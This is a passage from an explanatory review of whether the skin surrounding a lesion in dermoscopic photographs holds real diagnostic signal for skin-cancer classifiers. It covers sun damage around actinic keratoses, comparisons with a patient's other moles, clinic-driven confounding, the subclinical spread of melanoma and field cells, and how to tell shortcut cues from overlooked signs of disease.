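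The rates also depend on how the clinics chose which lesions to photograph. In two of the Queensland studies in the collection, researchers photographed every mole above 5 mm and any other lesion that worried somebody. In Sydney, short-term monitoring was for lesions that concerned the doctor or the patient. If doctors photograph moles on the back routinely but moles on the face only when they look odd, moles on the face will seem more dangerous than they are.

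### Sun damage around actinic keratoses

In one case, researchers examined a network's response to the background and found a cue that people could then use. The case involved pigmented actinic keratoses, brown variants of a rough, scaly growth. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Dermatologic Screening* attributes actinic keratoses to keratinocytes, the main cells of the outer skin, that have become abnormal through accumulated ultraviolet damage.

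In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl and colleagues trained a convolutional network, ResNet34, on HAM10000 to choose between seven diagnoses. In their main experiment, 302 doctors and other readers diagnosed images first alone and then with the network's probabilities for each diagnosis. The readers' accuracy rose from 63.6 to 77.0 percent. The gain was largest, at 31.5 percentage points, for actinic keratoses and the early carcinomas that the study grouped with them, so the readers seemed to be missing something when they diagnosed these lesions alone.

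In *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team*, an essay about the study, Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler write that they knew from earlier experiments that machines were much better than experts at this diagnosis. A reference suggested by a reviewer gave them the idea that the background might be the reason. They thought doctors focus on the lesion and disregard the skin around it.

To check, Tschandl and colleagues drew Grad-CAM heat maps for all the HAM10000 images and divided the average heat per pixel in the background by the average heat per pixel in the lesion. The ratio was 0.48 when the network predicted an actinic keratosis and 0.32 for the other diagnoses (p = 4.6 × 10⁻¹²), so the background counted for more in actinic keratosis predictions, though still less than the lesion. They concluded that the network had picked up chronic sun damage, which causes actinic keratoses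 and is always present around them.

They then taught this cue to 189 fourth-year medical students who had no training in skin cancer detection. The students heard a 30-minute introduction to dermoscopy and diagnosed 25 images, six of which showed actinic keratoses or early carcinomas. Next, the lecturer told them to look for sun-damaged skin around actinic keratoses, and the students took the same test again.

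| Images | Correct before the hint | Correct after the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Actinic keratoses and early carcinomas (6) | 32.5% | 47.3% |
| All 25 images | 55.2% | 59.1% |

A gain of 14.8 points on six of 25 images adds about 3.6 points to the overall score, which is nearly the whole improvement, so the students did about as well as before on the other 19 images. The hint named a diagnosis, and students could have got more of the keratoses right simply by choosing that diagnosis more often. But they would probably then have lost points on the other images, and on balance they didn't. However, no comparison group repeated the test without the hint, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the pictures twice.

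The study is better evidence that people can use sun damage as a cue than that the network used it. A heat map shows only a location, and nobody tested whether adding sun damage to a picture or removing it changed the network's prediction. About 90 percent of the HAM10000 images in this group came from the Queensland practice, so the network may also have recognised that practice's photographs. The same imbalance could have helped the students. If most of the keratoses in their test came from Queensland and most of the other lesions from Vienna, sun damage would have distinguished them better than it could within either clinic alone.

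Even so, the medical explanation does not depend on the network, and doctors could use the cue without one. The cue therefore differs from the colour patches, which have no medical justification.

The result does not automatically apply to melanoma, which arises from a different kind of cell and can appear on skin with little visible sun damage. *AΚtransU-Net* notes that actinic keratoses often occur among changes in the surrounding skin that are not yet visible, so doctors have to treat the whole area. Whether melanomas also have altered cells around them is a question for pathologists and geneticists. When a doctor is choosing between melanoma and a pigmented actinic keratosis, badly sun-damaged skin makes the keratosis more likely, although it also raises the patient's general risk of skin cancer.

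### The patient's other moles

Unlike age or sun damage, a patient's other moles can help a doctor decide which of two lesions on the same back is more suspicious. Most people have a predominant type of mole, and an "ugly duckling" that differs from it is suspicious even if it looks normal by the usual rules. Kittler traces the popularity of this approach to a 1998 article co-authored by the French dermatologist Jean-Jacques Grob, and points out that nobody has rigorously defined which differences count. The ugly duckling could be a pink lesion among brown ones or a large one among small ones. Conversely, an odd-looking mole is less alarming on a person whose moles all look odd.

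*A protocol for annotation of total body photography for machine learning* describes how to turn this into a calculation. A classification network converts each mole into a long list of numbers, and a statistical method called principal component analysis reduces the list to its most informative part. The program then measures the distance between every two moles a and b,

distance(a, b) = √ Σ (aₖ − bₖ)²

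where aₖ and bₖ are the k-th numbers on their lists. It flags any mole that lies far from the rest.

The first large test of whether such context helps, an international competition in 2020, was disappointing. It used the collection of Rotemberg and colleagues, which links each image to a patient. Kurtansky, Primiero and colleagues, in *Effect of patient-contextual skin images in human- and artificial intelligence-based diagnosis* (2025), report that the best 50 of 3,308 entries had AUCs between 0.943 and 0.949, but that few of them compared a patient's lesions. The competition is therefore weak evidence of how much a program could gain by doing so.

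In the same study, human readers judged a lesion, saw seven more lesions from the same patient, and judged the first one again. Their median sensitivity was 60.0 percent both times, and their median specificity went from 86.7 to 85.7 percent. The researchers caution that seven pictures without a view of the whole body may have been too few. This is reasonable, since seven moles may not show what is normal for a person who has two hundred. The pictures in the collection were also mostly of lesions that someone had a reason to photograph or monitor, so it may have lacked the ordinary moles that make an ugly duckling stand out.

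In *Automated triage of cancer-suspicious skin lesions with 3D total-body photography*, Kurtansky, Gillis and colleagues (2025) analysed the results of a 2024 competition that used images from a booth that photographs the whole body at once. Software cut out a 15 mm-wide square of skin around each lesion. The main test set had 370,704 lesions from 935 patients, with a median of 243 per patient, compared with 12 in the 2020 collection. Only 342 of the lesions were cancers, including 99 melanomas.

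The winning program combined the images with measurements of each lesion, basic facts about the patient, and comparisons with the patient's other lesions, such as its size relative to that patient's average. Kurtansky and colleagues retrained its final stage without the comparisons:

| | AUC, all skin cancers | Lesions to check per cancer found | AUC, melanoma | Lesions to check per melanoma found |
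|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the patient's other lesions | 0.967 | 51 | 0.962 | 212 |
| Without them | 0.956 | 73 | 0.954 | 299 |

The numbers of lesions to check are for a cut-off that catches 80 percent of the cancers or melanomas. The difference in AUC for all skin cancers was statistically significant (p < 0.001). Without the comparisons, a doctor would have to examine over 40 percent more lesions for each cancer found, even though the difference in AUC looks small.

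This is fairly good evidence that context helps when a program sees nearly all of a patient's lesions. It is less certain how much of the gain comes from spotting ugly ducklings, because the comparisons included the patient's total number of lesions, which is the same for every lesion on that patient and so cannot single one out. The rankings within patients are more direct evidence. In the 91 patients with a melanoma, the full program ranked a median of five lesions above the melanoma, and 28 percent of melanomas came first. If a doctor checked only the 15 highest-scoring lesions on each patient, the full program would catch 69 percent of melanomas, compared with 62 percent for the version without comparisons, counting each patient equally. The comparisons therefore seem to help somewhat in picking out the melanoma from a patient's other lesions, as the ugly duckling approach would predict.

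A classifier that receives one dermoscopic photograph cannot use this information, because none of it lies in the skin right beside the lesion. The patient's other moles therefore cannot explain the AUCs that Bissoto and colleagues got from the background, except where a second mole was in the frame.

### Two opposite claims about healthy skin

In discussing their experiments with lesion outlines, Maron and colleagues name two cues that a classifier could use in the surrounding skin: more blood vessels, and aging or damage from the sun. They write that both are associated with a higher risk of skin cancer. Attia and Mukherjee (2026) take the opposite view in *CAMEO*, a paper on retraining classifiers with artificial backgrounds. "The healthy skin around the lesion carries no diagnostic information," they write, and they consider a network that uses its tone to have learned a coincidence in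 the data.

As a general statement, the second claim is wrong. It fails for actinic keratoses, which are among the non-melanomas in the images that Attia and Mukherjee used for training. Even skin tone can also shift the probability of skin cancer. Tschandl and colleagues list a light complexion among the risk factors in one of their patient groups. When the lesion is in the image, a classifier may need the background very little. That could explain why Attia and Mukherjee found their classifier just as accurate after training it to disregard the background, so their result doesn't show that the background is uninformative.

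The claim is much more reasonable when comparing two lesions on the same patient. The skin around them has the same tone and often the same sun damage, and these shared features don't help distinguish the lesions, as in the example of the cheek. The claim is also reasonable as advice to developers, because the association between skin tone and melanoma in a public image collection may reflect which clinics supplied the images more than it reflects biology.

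Maron and colleagues are right about risk, but a risk factor is not necessarily a useful cue in a photograph. Their own networks could distinguish melanomas from moles largely without the surrounding skin. Blood vessels are also ambiguous, because years of sun exposure widen them across a whole cheek, which would make them a context cue. A reaction to a tumour would be strongest close to it and could point to a particular lesion. An image of one lesion with a narrow strip of skin around it may not be enough to distinguish sun damage from such a reaction.

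In the 2024 competition, the 500 best entries tended to give higher risk scores to lesions in redder skin (absolute correlation 0.31). The programs may have found a sign of melanoma in the skin. But 243 of the 342 cancers were carcinomas, which are often red and often arise in sun-damaged skin, so the correlation may have nothing to do with melanoma. The hospitals also differed in how often they used polarised light, which could affect how red the skin looks. Kurtansky and colleagues did not distinguish between these explanations.

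### When the skin gives away the clinic

A context cue becomes unsafe when its link to the diagnosis comes from the way the images were collected. Suppose that a referral centre and a screening clinic each supply 1,000 images. In this invented example, skin tone has no connection with melanoma in either place:

| | Light skin: melanomas / images | Dark skin: melanomas / images |
|---|---|---|
| Referral centre | 180 / 900 (20%) | 20 / 100 (20%) |
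| Screening clinic | 6 / 300 (2%) | 14 / 700 (2%) |
| Both together | 186 / 1,200 (15.5%) | 34 / 800 (4.3%) |

In the combined data, light skin seems to carry more than three times the risk of dark skin. A network trained on these data could learn to treat skin tone as evidence of melanoma, although it only indicates which clinic took the picture. If the referral centre used the network, it would start from a probability of about 4 percent for the centre's dark-skinned patients, instead of the correct 20 percent, and would miss more of their melanomas. Testing on images from the same two clinics would not reveal the mistake.

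Patient groups in real collections differ in ways that could produce this association. In Rotemberg and colleagues' data, the New York clinic selected patients with a confirmed melanoma, while one of the Queensland studies recruited people from the electoral roll. The Vienna patients were mostly of European descent with fair skin. Networks may also learn the opposite association. For example, some of the classifiers that DeGrave and colleagues audited rated lesions on darker skin as more malignant.

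The organisers of the 2024 competition supplied the hospital's name as an input, so programs did not have to guess the clinic from the skin. Adding age, sex, body site and hospital to the lesion measurements and patient comparisons raised the winning program's AUC from 0.949 to 0.957. Since all four went in together, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from medical facts about the patient and how much from knowing the hospital. Kurtansky and colleagues warn that anyone using these programs elsewhere must first test them on local patients and may have to recalibrate them.

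Even a sound cue puts patients who do not fit the pattern at a disadvantage. Melanoma is less common in the young, so a classifier that takes age into account will give a young patient's melanoma a lower score than an identical one in an older patient. With a single cut-off for everyone, it will miss more melanomas in the young, even if its probabilities are correct. Hiding age from the network doesn't guarantee equal performance. Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, trained networks on ISIC images with controlled mixtures of ages. The networks did best on the youngest patients whichever ages dominated the training data, and performance still declined with age in a version trained to suppress age information. Older skin may be harder to classify, perhaps because it has more harmless growths that resemble cancer.

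Doctors do not reliably catch these errors. When Tschandl and colleagues changed the network's output to favour a random wrong diagnosis, it misled experts as well as beginners, and the readers' accuracy fell a median of 6.3 points below what they had achieved without help. The same 155 readers had gained 9.5 points with the unaltered output.

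## Whether melanoma extends beyond the visible pigment

Age, body site and sun damage change the odds of melanoma for every lesion on the same cheek. The skin right beside a melanoma could contain a more specific cue if the tumour spread into that skin or arose from it. Pathologists find tumour cells beyond the visible border of many melanomas, and geneticists have found mutated cells there that look normal under the microscope. But a classifier could use either kind of cell only if it changed the skin's colour or texture in a photograph, and there is very little evidence that either does.

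### How a melanoma outgrows its visible border

Melanoma in situ is an early melanoma that has not grown below the epidermis, the outermost layer of the skin. Its most common subtype is lentigo maligna, a flat brown patch that usually appears on the face or neck after decades of sun exposure. *Recurrence Rate of Melanoma in Situ when Treated with Serial Disk Staged Excision* cites a lifetime risk of 2.2 to 4.7 percent that an untreated lentigo maligna will become invasive. Once it does, it has a similar outlook to other melanomas of the same depth.

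Normal melanocytes sit singly along the bottom of the epidermis and pass their pigment to neighbouring cells. Lentigo maligna spreads along the same layer. The skin turns brown where the abnormal cells are dense, but further out they may be so sparse that the skin looks normal. *Automated video-mosaicking approach for confocal microscopic imaging in vivo* compares these outermost cells, which have long thin branches, to the roots of a tree. It describes invasive tumours of this type as often millimetres wide on the surface and centimetres wide underneath.

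A melanoma can also extend well past the visible brown area if its flat, sideways-growing part makes no pigment. Anyone who outlines only the brown area in a photograph will then label some of the tumour as surrounding skin. A network that reacted to this tissue would have detected part of the melanoma itself that the annotator had missed.

Some melanomas also have satellites, which are small deposits of tumour separated from the main mass. Many are visible only under a microscope. Pathologists have not always agreed on what counts as a satellite, so estimates of their frequency are hard to compare. A microscopic satellite below the epidermis would probably have little effect on the skin's surface colour.

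### Measuring the spread

Most measurements of how far melanoma extends beyond the visible pigment come from surgery. In Mohs surgery, the surgeon cuts out the lesion with a narrow rim of normal-looking skin, freezes the tissue and examines its whole outer edge under a microscope. If tumour cells reach the edge anywhere, the surgeon removes another strip there and checks again. Staged excision repeats these steps over several visits, usually because the laboratory embeds the tissue in wax, which takes longer than freezing but gives clearer sections. The total width of skin removed before the edge is free of tumour is a rough measure of how far the tumour reached.

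Medical Xpress' *Mohs effective for melanoma in situ of trunk, extremities* (2016) reports results for 882 melanomas in situ on the trunk and limbs. *Review of Tumor Margins for Lentigo Maligna with Staged Surgical Excision* covers 65 lentigo maligna lesions. For these and three other series, the table shows the share of tumours that each margin of normal-looking skin removed completely.

| Tumours | Number | 5 mm | 6 mm | 9 mm | 12 mm |
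|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lentigo maligna, staged excision | 65 | 89% | – | – | – |
| Melanoma in situ, mapped in Mohs surgery | 42 | 24% | – | – | – |
| Lentigo maligna, South African patients | 64 | – | 61% | 72% | 91% |
| Melanoma in situ, trunk and limbs | 882 | – | 83% | 97% | – |
| In situ and invasive melanoma, Mohs surgery | 2,114 | – | about 82% | – | – |

Reported clearance rates with a 5 mm margin range from 24 to 89 percent. For lentigo maligna, most are closer to the lower figure. *From Excision to Immunity* (2026) says that 5 mm clears fewer than half of these tumours and that abnormal melanocytes can extend more than 0.5 to 2 cm past the visible border. The staged-excision review suggests that its unusually good result may come from differences in tissue processing, staining or the tumours themselves. Some stains colour more of the melanocytes than others, so a laboratory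 using a more sensitive stain will find cells further out.

About one in six of the 882 tumours on the trunk and limbs extended beyond 6 mm. Lentigo maligna occurs mainly on the head and neck, so this casts doubt on the suggestion that only lentigo maligna needs a surgical margin of more than 5 mm, which is mentioned in *Comparison of surgical margins for lentigo maligna versus melanoma in situ* (Kunishige, Doan and colleagues, 2019).

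These figures are less precise than they look. In *Surgical margins for melanoma in situ*, which covers 1,120 tumours, the smallest margin was 6 mm and each further layer added 3 mm. A tumour with cells 6.5 mm beyond the border therefore counts as 9 mm. A tumour with cells 1 mm beyond the border counts as 6 mm, and so does one with no cells beyond it. The figure of 83 percent includes both kinds, so it doesn't show how many melanomas have tumour cells in the first few millimetres of skin, the strip most likely to appear in a photograph.

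A biopsy can also make the surgical margin look smaller than it is. MDedge reports a dispute over a study that supported a 5 mm margin for melanoma in situ. The Mohs surgeon John Zitelli objected that the biopsies had already removed 2 to 3 mm of normal-looking skin before anyone measured the 5 mm, so the real margin was 7 to 8 mm. He also pointed out that the study had excluded lesions that extended far beyond their visible edges.

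Other studies probably have the opposite bias. Friedman, Scolyer and colleagues (2021), in *Melanoma in situ*, found 31 studies of margins for these tumours. None were randomised, and most were retrospective studies of patients from a single surgeon or hospital, typically with lentigo maligna or head and neck tumours. Surgeons have the most reason to choose a layer-by-layer operation when they cannot see where a lesion ends, so the average melanoma in a dermoscopic collection may spread less than those in these studies.

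The spread is also uneven around the lesion. In a series of 52 melanomas that a Mohs team mapped in detail, the widest margin was on average 3.7 mm wider than the narrowest. The difference was at least 5 mm in 20 cases and at least 10 mm in five. A photograph could therefore show tumour-free skin on one side of a melanoma and skin containing tumour cells on the other, with no obvious difference between them.

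Reflectance confocal microscopy can map some of this without cutting. It shines a laser into the skin and uses the reflected light to form an image sharp enough to show individual cells. Each image covers a tiny area, so *Automated video-mosaicking approach* joins video frames into a larger map that a surgeon can use to plan the operation. According to *Handheld reflectance confocal microscopy*, a surgeon might want such a map for lentigo maligna because a dermatoscope seems unable to detect individual abnormal melanocytes at the edge of the lesion, and cutting too widely on a face does unnecessary harm.

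### Sun damage blurs the edge under the microscope

The measured distances depend on which cells the pathologist counts as tumour. At the rim of a lentigo maligna, the only sign of tumour may be single abnormal melanocytes scattered along the base of the epidermis. *Lentigo maligna mimicking invasive melanoma in Mohs surgery* points out that skin with long-term sun damage can also contain single, mildly abnormal melanocytes. If a pathologist counts these as tumour, the surgeon removes more skin and the recorded extension increases, although the melanoma may have ended several millimetres earlier. Some surgeons therefore sample sun-damaged skin away from the lesion to see what is normal for that patient.

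Sun damage may not explain all the extra melanocytes. Dermatology Times' *Melanoma subtleties* reports that researchers at the Medical University of South Carolina found significantly denser melanocytes in skin beside melanomas than beside basal and squamous cell carcinomas, which also tend to arise in sun-damaged skin. Sunlight alone would probably not produce this difference unless the patients or body sites in the two groups differed.

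The extra melanocytes could be a thin outer part of the tumour, or harmless cells that have multiplied in response to it. They could also have been there first, if melanomas tend to start where melanocytes are already crowded. *A Review of Key Biological and Molecular Events Underpinning Transformation of Melanocytes* says extra melanocytes are common at the edges of lentigo maligna and may account for some recurrences. That link to recurrence would fit the first explanation best.

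### What surgical margins imply

Surgeons remove normal-looking skin around every melanoma, but the width of that margin doesn't measure how far the tumour has spread. *Cutaneous Melanoma Management* (2025) gives the Australian and European recommendations as 5 to 10 mm for melanoma in situ, 1 cm for the thinnest invasive melanomas and 2 cm for thick ones. These margins are meant to reduce the risk of recurrence, which can also come from satellites or undetected cells, so a recommended margin of 2 cm doesn't mean that tumour cells usually lie 2 cm away. The 5 mm margin is based even less on measurement, because it dates from a 1992 consensus opinion.

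The randomised trials do not settle the matter either. Six trials between 1980 and 2004 compared wider with narrower margins, and none found that wider margins significantly reduced local recurrence or improved survival in the long term. This is good evidence about treatment, but it does not show that the narrower operations removed every tumour cell. A few scattered cells may have remained in both groups without ever growing, and a trial that counts recurrences and deaths would not detect them. Survival also depends heavily on whether the cancer had already reached other organs before the operation. Friedman and colleagues found no randomised trials for melanoma in situ, the stage at which subclinical extension matters most.

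Among newer trials, MelMarT-II compares margins of 1 and 2 cm for melanomas of intermediate and greater thickness. The Dutch NORMA and Swedish Watch-and-Wait studies test whether patients can skip the second, wider operation if the first one removed the whole visible tumour with clear edges. If these patients do well, most of them probably did not need the wider operation, though their remaining skin could still contain abnormal cells.

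Recurrence is more informative for lentigo maligna. In published series, lentigo maligna came back in 5.7 to 27.3 percent of patients after ordinary excision, in which a pathologist normally checks only part of the edge. In the series of 2,114 melanomas, where surgeons checked the whole edge with a melanocyte stain, 7 of 1,419 primary tumours (0.5 percent) recurred locally over an average of 3.7 years. The tumours and the length of follow-up differ, so these figures can't establish how much checking the whole edge reduces recurrence. But the lower rate is what we would expect if ordinary excision often leaves living tumour in skin that looks normal.

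### Field cells around acral melanomas

Tumour cells in the studies above look at least slightly abnormal under the microscope. Around acral melanomas, which arise on the palms and soles and under the nails, researchers have found melanocytes that look normal but carry some of the tumour's genetic changes.

In *Distribution and Significance of Occult Intraepidermal Tumor Cells Surrounding Primary Melanoma*, North, Kageshita and colleagues (2008) used two methods to study the skin around 19 of these tumours. Array comparative genomic hybridisation measures how many copies of each stretch of DNA a tissue contains, and can reveal genes that a tumour has amplified, or copied many extra times. Fluorescent in situ hybridisation attaches a glowing probe to one such gene in a slice of skin. A normal cell shows two bright dots, one for each copy of the gene, while a cell with the amplification shows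 many. North and colleagues could therefore identify individual altered melanocytes in skin that a pathologist would have called normal.

They found these "field cells" in 16 of 19 cases (84 percent), and only in the epidermis. The cells extended a mean of 6.1 mm beyond the in situ melanomas and 4.5 mm beyond the invasive ones. These distances start at the border a pathologist sees under the microscope, so the distance from the edge of the pigment could be greater. Neither the depth nor the diameter of the tumour predicted how far the field cells reached. Wang, Fukushima and colleagues (2024), in *The genetic evolution of acral melanoma*, cite cases in which field cells extended 20 mm or more.

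*Acral lentiginous melanoma* explains that pathologists overlook field cells because the cells are not clearly more numerous than normal melanocytes, not clearly in the wrong place and not markedly abnormal in shape. They may still be dangerous, because acral melanomas recur locally two to five times as often as other melanomas, sometimes up to 15 years later and at a distance from the scar.

Field cells may have spread from the tumour, or the tumour may have grown from them. North and colleagues favoured the second explanation because the field cells' genetic profile resembled a stage before melanoma in situ. Wang and colleagues strengthened the case by sequencing 139 tissue samples from 37 patients, including early and late parts of the same tumours. In 29 of the 37 melanomas, they found hailstorms, their term for dense clusters of DNA gains and losses that include amplified genes. Of the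 64 hailstorms, 59 were already present in the earliest in situ tissue. Other mutations, including several that drive cell growth, often appeared only in later parts of the tumour.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the amplifications come first and spread through melanocytes that still look normal. In some places these cells then multiply into a visible melanoma. The evidence on these normal-looking cells comes from earlier studies, but the proposed order of events fits it well. Sunlight is an unlikely cause, since palms and soles get little of it. Only five of the 37 tumours had the typical pattern of mutations from ultraviolet light, and Wang and colleagues think the pattern arose after those tumours had started.

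The same may not be true around a melanoma on the back. Only 27 of 358 melanomas from non-acral skin (7.5 percent) had hailstorms, compared with 78 percent of acral melanomas. The rarity of hailstorms also makes field cells harder to find around non-acral melanomas. The method detects these cells only by their amplified genes, so it could miss a field around a melanoma that has no amplification. The acral evidence is of limited use for the public image collections, because most of their pictures come from light-skinned patients, in whom acral melanomas are a small share of melanomas.

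### Mutated melanocytes in sun-exposed skin

For ordinary skin, the best evidence comes from the DNA of single melanocytes. A single cell contains too little DNA to sequence reliably, so geneticists at the University of California, San Francisco, grew each melanocyte into a small colony and copied its DNA. Copying introduces errors that can look like mutations. To catch these, the team also sequenced the RNA, the working copies a cell makes of its active genes. A real mutation should appear in both the DNA and the RNA, but a copying error should not. The team analysed 133 melanocytes from 19 sites on six light-skinned donors aged 63 to 85.

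The cells had an average of 7.9 mutations per million letters of DNA, with a range from less than 1 to more than 32. In 24 of the 133 cells, the team found a total of 29 mutations already linked to cancer. Fifteen came from skin next to a melanoma, four from skin next to a basal cell carcinoma and ten from skin elsewhere. This does not mean that such mutations are more common near melanomas, because the team sampled unequal numbers of cells from each place. Most of the 29 mutations were weak, and none was BRAF V600E, the most common growth-driving mutation in moles and melanomas.

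The team had samples from the backs of five donors. The two with a skin cancer next to the sampled area had the most heavily mutated melanocytes, and more than half of these cells had more mutations than a typical melanoma. For the one donor whose melanoma was also available, the tumour and the surrounding melanocytes had no mutations in common, so the surrounding cells had not spread from the tumour and were not closely related to it. They had about as many mutations as the tumour, which suggests that the same decades of sunlight had damaged both, rather than the tumour altering the skin around it.

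The result comes from one patient, and the sample could have missed a few stray tumour cells. Only about 38 percent of the sorted melanocytes grew into colonies, so the colonies could also overrepresent some kinds of cell. Still, the result differs sharply from that in acral melanomas, whose field cells share the tumour's amplifications.

The team found nine pairs or trios of related melanocytes in normal skin, identified by their shared mutations. In four of these groups, the shared mutations included one linked to cancer. Patches of mutated melanocytes can therefore spread through skin without any visible lesion. *Mutational Landscapes of Normal Skin and Their Potential Implications* (2024) describes sun-exposed skin as the most heavily mutated of all normal tissues, full of clones with cancer mutations. An older person with a harmless mole on a sunburnt back probably has such patches next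 to the mole too. If so, the patches would not help distinguish the mole from a melanoma.

*Somatic mutations distinguish melanocyte subpopulations in human skin* (Tandukar, Deivendran and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to 297 melanocytes from 31 donors, about half of them from the earlier experiments. Heavily mutated skin also contained melanocytes with few mutations. Tandukar and colleagues think these cells spend much of their lives in hair follicles, sheltered from the sun, and move out to replace damaged ones. The skin beside a melanoma is therefore a mixture of cells with very different histories. In samples from three patients, all the normal skin next to the melanomas had solar elastosis (a breakdown of the skin's elastic fibres after long sun exposure), which again fits shared sun damage.

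A less conclusive comparison, *Genetic Evolution of Melanoma* (2026), covers 46 genes in healthy skin, moles and melanomas from the same patients, with complete sets of samples from 14 people. The medians were 70 mutations per million DNA letters in healthy skin, 88 in moles and 134 in melanomas, but the differences were not statistically significant. The study also compares healthy skin with tumours, which doesn't show whether a melanoma itself affects the skin around it. Testing that would require skin from near the tumour and from equally sun-exposed places further away.

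### Whether a photograph could show it

These cells could affect a photograph in several ways. A higher density of melanocytes might darken the skin slightly. White blood cells often gather around a melanoma, and the inflammation might redden its edge. Tandukar and colleagues found that heavily mutated melanocytes grown in a dish were larger, had more branches and had more active pigmentation genes. If they behave the same way in the body, they could tint the skin, although sun-damaged skin around a mole would have the same tint. The field cells of acral melanoma are less likely to show in a photograph because their numbers are close to normal.

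Doctors have had little success finding the edge of lentigo maligna with a dermatoscope. *Automated video-mosaicking approach* reports the same for Wood's lamp, an ultraviolet light that makes differences in pigment easier to see. This suggests that the edge has no obvious visible sign, but a network might still detect a colour difference too faint for people to see.

A classifier could detect melanoma beyond the visible pigment only if the tumour cells there changed the average colour or texture of many pixels, because its images are too coarse to show individual cells. If a photograph shows 20 mm of skin and the network receives it at 299 by 299 pixels, each pixel covers 0.067 mm, several times the width of a typical melanocyte's body. A network can pool thousands of pixels, so it might in principle detect even a tiny change. In practice, the change would have to stand out from tanning,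 uneven lighting and the shadow near the edge of the lens, which also affect whole areas of the picture.

*Normal and melanoma skin visualized, quantified and compared by in vivo photoacoustic imaging* (2025) used a more sensitive instrument. It sends pulses of light into the skin, where pigment and blood absorb them, warm up slightly and give off ultrasound. A computer uses the ultrasound to estimate how much melanin, haemoglobin and collagen the tissue contains. In 74 patients with possible melanomas, the lesions had significantly more of all three than the normal-looking skin next to them. In one melanoma patient, the signals for blood and melanin in the adjacent skin were too weak to show up in the image.

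That comparison groups benign and malignant lesions together and contrasts them with the surrounding skin. It therefore cannot show whether skin beside a melanoma differs from skin beside a mole, which is the difference a classifier would need. Photoacoustic imaging also measures properties that an ordinary photograph does not record, so a positive result would still need to be tested with a dermatoscope. None of these pathological, genetic or imaging studies demonstrates a sign of melanoma in the surrounding skin that is visible in ordinary dermoscopy.

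Such a sign could at least fall within the photograph. If a lesion 10 mm wide lies in the centre of a square photograph 20 mm wide, there are 5 mm of skin on each side and about 9 mm toward each corner. The squares in the 2024 competition on total-body photographs were only 15 mm wide, which leaves 2.5 mm on each side of the same lesion. Subclinical extension of 5 or 6 mm would reach the edge of either picture, and could then be harder to notice because there might be no unaffected skin for comparison. It would also be much wider than the strip over which annotators typically disagree.

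In their experiment, Bissoto and colleagues covered about 70 percent of each picture with a box. On the 20 mm photograph, the box would end about 3.4 mm outside the lesion. Some melanomas have tumour cells further out than that, so the uncovered rim of the picture could still contain them.

It is possible to estimate how much such cells could contribute at best. Imagine a network that recognised every melanoma with cells more than 6 mm beyond the border and never made this mistake with a benign lesion. Among the melanomas in situ of the trunk and limbs, 17 percent would qualify. The network would rank these correctly and have to guess on the rest:

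AUC = 0.17 × 1 + 0.83 × 0.5 = 0.585

The network would have to recognise 38 percent of melanomas in this way to reach 0.69, the rough estimate for the background in the Bissoto experiment once the geometry of the box is removed. The South African lentigo maligna cases would just meet that threshold, since 39 percent of them extended beyond 6 mm, but the ISIC Archive contains melanomas of many kinds. Including cells closer to the border could raise that share, but any real network would miss some cases and raise false alarms on others.

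## How to tell a shortcut from a missed sign of cancer

In 2019, Bissoto and colleagues doubted that the rim of the image still visible around the large black box they had placed over it had medical value, because nothing in the rim could be scored under the medical scoring rules. But those rules would be the same whether or not dermatologists had overlooked a sign there, so they aren't evidence against an overlooked sign.

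The paper isn't quite consistent on this point either, because it counts the skin's blood vessels among the clinically meaningful features that remain visible around the lesion's silhouette. The large box also leaves some skin visible, so a little of that information could remain. A year later, Bissoto and colleagues conceded that "there might still be cogent, legitimate information in the skin around the lesion". Doctors do seem to have overlooked the sun damage around actinic keratoses, although that damage is a context cue rather than a trace of a tumour.

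The opposite mistake is to treat an AUC above 0.5 as evidence of a missed sign. By Bayes' rule,

odds of a missed sign after the result = odds before × P(AUC above 0.5 | missed sign) / P(AUC above 0.5 | shortcut only)

A shortcut and a missed sign of cancer both predict an AUC above 0.5, so finding one hardly changes the odds between them. A higher AUC would not help. For melanomas in situ of the trunk and limbs, tumour cells more than 6 mm beyond the border could give an AUC of at most about 0.585, so a much higher value would suggest that something else was contributing. Bissoto and colleagues were right to suspect a shortcut first, but the better reason is that these pictures certainly contain artifacts, while nobody has demonstrated a visible sign of melanoma in the surrounding skin.

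A network's success where a doctor fails is also weak evidence that it has found a missed sign of disease. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) hid the lungs in chest X-rays and showed some of the pictures to a radiology resident, who found only 2 of 35 conditions. Networks trained on X-rays with a rectangle over the lungs had an AUC of at least 0.74 even for pneumonia. The networks must have used something the resident did not recognise, but it could as easily have been a trace of the equipment as a trace of disease.

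### A similar dispute about the eye

Researchers have argued most confidently for a missed sign in glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve. Doctors diagnose it mainly from the optic disc, the spot where the nerve leaves the eye. In *Deep learning on fundus images detects glaucoma beyond the optic disc*, Hemelings, Elen and colleagues (2021) trained networks on retinal photographs from a hospital in Leuven, Belgium, after covering the disc in each one with a black circle. The circle was always the same size, so it could not reveal the size of the disc.

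The network's AUC was 0.94 on whole pictures, fell to 0.88 when the circle covered 30 percent of the picture's width, and stayed about the same up to 60 percent. On 1,200 pictures from a public collection, it still had an AUC of 0.80 with the largest circle. Hemelings and colleagues think the network detected thinning of the nerve fibres that run across the retina. Doctors know this sign but can see it in photographs only after about half of the fibres have gone. Heat maps for the covered pictures were brightest where the fibre layer is thickest, which supports this explanation.

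Age could also explain the result. Glaucoma was present in none of the pictures of patients under 20 and in 82 percent of those of patients aged 80 or over. Ranking the pictures by the study's five age bands alone gives an AUC of about 0.78, so a network that could estimate age from the retina might achieve much of the 0.88 without detecting nerve damage. Signs of age would probably extend across the whole retina and appear in pictures from other hospitals too, so they could explain both the flat curve and the success on the public collection. Comparing patients of the same age would show how much of the AUC could come from the nerve fibres.

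Sourget and colleagues found no comparable effect in a smaller collection of 1,345 eye photographs. The AUC was 0.58 with the disc hidden and 0.44 with a rectangle that also hid the disc's shape. But it was only 0.68 on whole photographs, so the collection may have been too small for the networks to learn a subtle sign.

### What each explanation predicts

If melanoma changes the surrounding skin, the cue a classifier finds there should usually be strongest at the lesion's border and fade with distance. It should still appear in images from other hospitals and cameras, but not around benign lesions that doctors removed because they suspected melanoma. It should also appear where a pathologist finds altered tissue under the microscope, and not at other places equally far from the border.

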